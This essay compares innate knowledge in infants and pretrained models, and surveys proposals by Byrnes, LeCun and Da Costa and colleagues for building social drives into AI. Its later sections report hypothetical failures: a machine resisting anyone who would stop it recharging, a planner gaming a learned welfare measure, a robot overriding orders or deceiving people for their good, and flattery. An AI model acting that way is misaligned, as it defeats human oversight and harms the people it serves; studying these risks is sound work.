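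These learned mechanisms are less dependable than a rule in a program. Griffiths and colleagues note that the circuits built from them often fail after changes in wording that people would hardly notice. But people also depart from strict rules. For example, both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

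In 2017, Lake and his co-authors doubted that ordinary training would produce compositionality. This paper, which Lake also co-wrote, reports that language models handle unfamiliar combinations well. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Lake and his co-authors still see a gap between networks and people, but they think it is smaller than ever. This is a real concession to those who wanted machines to learn the core ingredients.

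### Evolution, childhood or neither?

Whether a pretrained model has strong innate priors depends on whether we take its starting point to be before or after pretraining. Before pretraining, it has only its architecture, its learning rule and random weights. After pretraining, it has a very rich set of priors even before its first prompt. In this respect pretraining plays the role of evolution, since it ends before the model is given a user's problem, and every copy of the model starts with the results.

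Evolution also spares animals from having to learn some things through life-threatening mistakes. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which would be better off with some built-in ability. A pretrained model likewise starts a new task with some abilities already in place, although no engineer had to work out what it would need.

A genome can pass on much less information than a large pretrained model can store. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights has a capacity of $1.6\times10^{12}$ bits, about 1,600 times Shuvaev and colleagues' estimate for the human genome. The model has room for the plot of every famous novel, so its priors can include far more content than an infant's.

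Pretraining resembles childhood in that a single network learns by adjusting its connections in response to its input, but it requires far more data. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, whereas language models use trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Networks trained on about as much language as a child receives have much weaker abilities.

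The people who wrote a language model's training text already knew that cups are solid and that hidden toys still exist, and their writing reflects that knowledge. In that respect, pretraining is closer to schooling than to evolution or infancy, since an infant has to learn about objects without being told about them. Models that learn from video avoid most of this problem, but they have not yet learned everything Spelke attributes to infants.

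Pretraining has weakened the case for writing core knowledge into AI systems by hand much more than the case for core knowledge in infants. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks have shown humanlike compositionality and rapid learning only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. They want researchers to find out whether a network could develop the same abilities from the kind of experience a child has. When they wrote, networks trained on child-sized amounts of text, or on video from children's head cameras, did not yet have strong abilities of this kind.

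## Can motives be built in as well as knowledge?

Giving a network everything a child knows about people would not give it a motive to comfort someone crying. Animals start life with drives as well as ways of learning. Hunger makes food rewarding, for example, and pain makes injury unpleasant. Genes can build these drives fairly directly, because an empty stomach or a burnt paw sends the brain much the same signal in every member of a species.

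Social drives are harder to explain. Suppose people are born with a tendency to find another person's distress unpleasant. A child has to learn the concepts of distress and of particular people, so genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how internal symbols come to be connected to what they stand for. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes gives the example of hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you are cute. Hearing the same about Fang might feel quite different, but both remarks reach the brain through the same channels. Connecting a drive to the part of the brain that handles speech would therefore not be enough to explain the difference.

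### A brain in two parts

Byrnes, who suggested a brainstem explanation for the chicks' search for hidden objects, has a similar theory of drives. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), he argues that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex and cerebellum, produces nothing useful until it has learned to, though some of that learning may happen before birth. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem and the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem contains innate reflexes and crude detectors, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

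Byrnes thinks the cortex has innate learning rules, large-scale wiring and sensitive periods, so his theory is not a blank-slate one. This puts him close to Elman and colleagues. His view of the brainstem is closer to that of Spelke, who suspects that core systems lie in deep brain structures.

*Two subsystems* (2022), from the same series of essays, uses this division to explain why the brain processes vision twice. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which often means a diving bird. The visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genes cannot connect an escape reflex to neurons that have not yet learned to do so. The brainstem therefore needs its own detector.

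A crude detector can also train the rest of the brain. People get nervous when told there is a spider behind them, even if they haven't seen it. Byrnes attributes this to "short-term predictors", circuits that learn which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to come just before a brainstem reaction. After someone has seen a few real spiders, the word "spider" can set off the reaction too. The innate part supplies the labels and a general learner learns from them, as with the mover detector that found hands.

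### How someone else's distress could become unpleasant

Byrnes uses the same components to explain compassion. Suppose that you notice that your friend Zoe looks upset:

1. A brainstem detector responds to her face or voice and switches on a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person".
2. This signal draws your attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body.
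3. The parts of your cortex that usually represent your own feelings settle on the feeling that best fits the thought of Zoe, which is displeasure.
4. A short-term predictor that has learned to recognise your own displeasure responds to this activity.
5. Because the signal from step 1 is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe's feelings.
6. Since Zoe is a friend, it makes the thought of her displeasure unpleasant for you. If she were an enemy, it would make the thought pleasant.

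The predictor solves the grounding problem because it learns from your own displeasure, which the Steering Subsystem can detect without any concept of Zoe. But if it also learned during step 3, each encounter with an upset friend would teach it that this activity does not mean you are upset, and it would gradually stop responding. Byrnes therefore proposes that it learns only while you are attending to your own body.

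A simplified formula for the resulting motive is

$$m=g\,a\,f\,p$$

Here $g$ is 1 when the signal from step 1 is on and 0 otherwise, $a$ is how much seems to be at stake, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $p$ runs from −1 if the other person seems very displeased to 1 if they seem very pleased. With invented numbers:

| Who looks upset | $a$ | $f$ | $p$ | Motive $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
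| A neighbour you like | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| A boss you like equally | 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| A rival you dislike | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

The boss's unhappiness is twice as unpleasant as the neighbour's, while the rival's is enjoyable. Byrnes does not think high stakes have a purely multiplicative effect, because they can also be overwhelming in themselves.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. Eye contact activates it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want them to be pleased with you in particular. If so, people who respond strongly to eye contact but weakly to a voice across the room should care more about being admired, relative to how much compassion they feel. He suggests that thrill-seekers may fit this description, but he has not checked.

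### How strong is the evidence?

There is little direct evidence for the compassion circuit. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and released only those trapped rats they were friendly towards. He accepts that a simpler drive, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat, could explain both results. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

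The claim that the cortex learns from scratch has more support. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements and takes over only gradually during the first year and beyond. He also thinks all regions of the cortex run much the same algorithm, which would make sense if each region learns its function from its input. Sur's ferrets, whose auditory cortex came to process vision, fit this idea well.

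Another argument concerns granule cells, of which the adult cerebellum has about 50 billion. They seem to mix incoming signals in a way that is random in fine detail, and even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. Any circuit that receives a random mixture has to learn what it means. But Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from how many facts about the mind he has explained on this assumption. That is weaker evidence, because he both devised the explanations and judged them.

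Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree with him, along with Tenenbaum, one of the researchers behind the core ingredients. A commenter on the essay objected more specifically, and pointed out that the cortex contains orderly maps of the senses that are similar in species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution. Its visual neurons respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, even in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept closed. The commenter also asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start if it could.

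Byrnes notes that retinal waves could train the brain before the eyes open, as simulated waves did for Pandey and colleagues' transformers, so the preference for particular angles is not conclusive evidence. The question about evolution is harder to answer, because Shuvaev and colleagues showed that short rules can give a network useful connections before it learns anything.

A cortex that starts with line detectors would still be far from having a concept of distress. But if core-knowledge theorists are right that infants start with a system for representing beings who share feelings, genes might be able to connect a drive to that system directly, without most of Byrnes's steps. Marblestone (in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone*) and others from 2016 suggested that innate differences between regions of the cortex might also specify different cost functions, meaning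 that each region learns by minimising a different kind of error.

### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

Yann LeCun proposed a similar division for machines in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, a perception module describes the current situation and a world model predicts how different actions would change it. An actor then looks for the actions with the lowest cost. One component of that cost, the intrinsic cost, measures immediate discomfort and does not change with training. The other, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

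Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. The short route has an immediate cost of 1, but the critic predicts a further cost of 8 because the battery will run out. The long route has an immediate cost of 2 and a predicted further cost of 1. The robot takes the long route because the total cost is 3, compared with 9 for the short route.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that the machine's behaviour does not drift in a bad direction. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this cost could cover damage to the machine and violations of behavioural rules that programmers wrote in. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant.

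A machine can detect its own "hunger" with a battery gauge, but no gauge measures a person's pain. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost gets its information from the perception module, which learns. Suppose when engineers write the cost, one number in that module's output tracks whether people are smiling. After more training, the same number might track something else, and the fixed cost would reward that instead. The engineers could prevent this by stopping the perception module from learning. They could also let the link between perception and cost keep learning, as Byrnes's predictors do, but then the drive would no longer be completely fixed.

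LeCun (2023) kept the intrinsic cost and the critic in slides for a talk at MIT. Researchers have since built and tested candidates for the world model, such as V-JEPA, but V-JEPA has no drives. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) makes a broader proposal for a control system that would also adjust a learner's rewards, for instance to encourage it to explore. The paper notes that AI researchers have developed only separate pieces of such a system.

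Byrnes objects to LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its designers intend.) He argues that drives such as hunger and curiosity could set a machine against the people in charge of it. For example, a machine that has to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging.

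Byrnes also doubts that the social drives would work. LeCun does not say how to build them, so Byrnes imagines one method. People rate video frames for how much joy or pain they show, a network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost. People strapped to beds and given constant heroin might get excellent scores, since they would seem happy and might thank the machine. The machine might also find that films with certain odd textures score higher than any real person. The critic could make similar mistakes about plans unlike anything in its experience.

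Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have had a better method in mind, but any learned measure of human welfare would face the same difficulty. A capable planner searches for whatever scores best, so it is likely to find cases where the measure is wrong. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might help.

### Learning what other people want

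*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) starts with concepts instead of drives. It proposes that a machine learn a model of the world that includes other agents and what those agents want. There are far too many possible models to search, so core knowledge would be used to make some more probable than others from the start.

One example from Da Costa and colleagues is the assumption that agents can affect each other at a distance but objects cannot. If a person waves and another person waves back, they say, a machine with this assumption can infer with certainty that at least one of them is an agent. But two magnets would then also count as evidence of an agent, so it would be safer to make the assumption a soft preference. Da Costa and colleagues report that a later program in the same line of work as EMPA used core knowledge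 in this softer way, and that its learning became more like people's.

Their proposal uses active inference, a theory that describes perception and action as ways of making the world fit an agent's model of it. In this theory, the model describes how things should be as well as how they are, so a machine that infers someone's model also learns their preferences. They define harm to a person as $-\log P(d)$, where $P(d)$ is the probability that the person's model gives to what happens to them. If someone's model gives a warm house a probability of 0.9 and a cold one 0.1, the harm is 0.11 in a warm house and 2.30 in a cold one. But people can expect things they do not want. Someone with a chronic illness may expect to wake up in pain every day, and a machine that confused this expectation with a preference would calculate little harm from the pain.

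As an illustration, Da Costa and colleagues write a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The robot chooses the action $a$ that minimises

$$G(a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(h\mid a,d)\,\|\,P(h\mid d)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(o\mid h,d)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the person's harm, $d$ is now the robot's data, and $o$ is what the robot will observe. The first term measures how far the robot's predicted harm is from the target its designers set. Suppose the target is a 99% chance of low harm. An action with a 90% chance of low harm scores 0.14 on this term, and an action with a 50% chance scores 1.61, so the robot prefers the safer action. The second term is larger when the robot's observations would be a poor guide to how the person is doing, which gives the robot a reason to ask.

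The formula does not guarantee obedience. Da Costa and colleagues expect such a robot to learn to follow orders, because disobedience usually causes harm as they define it. But it would ignore an order if it judged that the person would be better off as a result, and it might deceive people for their own good. They suggest limiting what such machines can do until the machines understand people well enough.

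Only parts of this proposal exist. AXIOM, a program that learns models of objects, mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps. This is evidence that assumptions about objects can speed up learning, but the games did not require AXIOM to care about anyone. Da Costa and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop agents that can represent other agents whose models differ from their own, and that the Laws are a long way from working beyond toy examples.

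### Concepts without motives, and motives without concepts

Core-knowledge priors could help give a machine the same concept of a person that its designers have. If programmers build in a category for agents, they know where to find it and can attach a goal to it. Genes cannot do this with a concept that the cortex has yet to learn. But understanding people does not make a machine care about them. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand other people but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, and Da Costa and colleagues warn that a machine could use its understanding to manipulate people. A machine can also misread what people want, for instance by mistaking a bad habit for a preference.

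Innate training signals can supply the missing motive, even before the learner has any relevant concepts. But they are only as reliable as the detectors that produce them. A crude detector is enough to guide a chick's imprinting, but a powerful machine that relied on one could seek out or create things that trigger it, such as pictures of smiling faces.

Byrnes's circuit partly avoids this problem, because it responds to the learner's beliefs about someone's feelings as well as to a face. But copying the human version could make a machine enjoy the suffering of anyone it classed as an enemy. If engineers removed that response, the machine might still want to be liked, and that desire could reward flattery as much as help.

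The two approaches could work together, with core knowledge identifying people and their feelings and a fixed signal making those feelings matter to the agent. Researchers could test this in a simulated world by training some agents with both, some with only one and some with neither. They could then see which agents help a person who shows distress in an unfamiliar way, and which still help when a picture of a happy face is easier to obtain.
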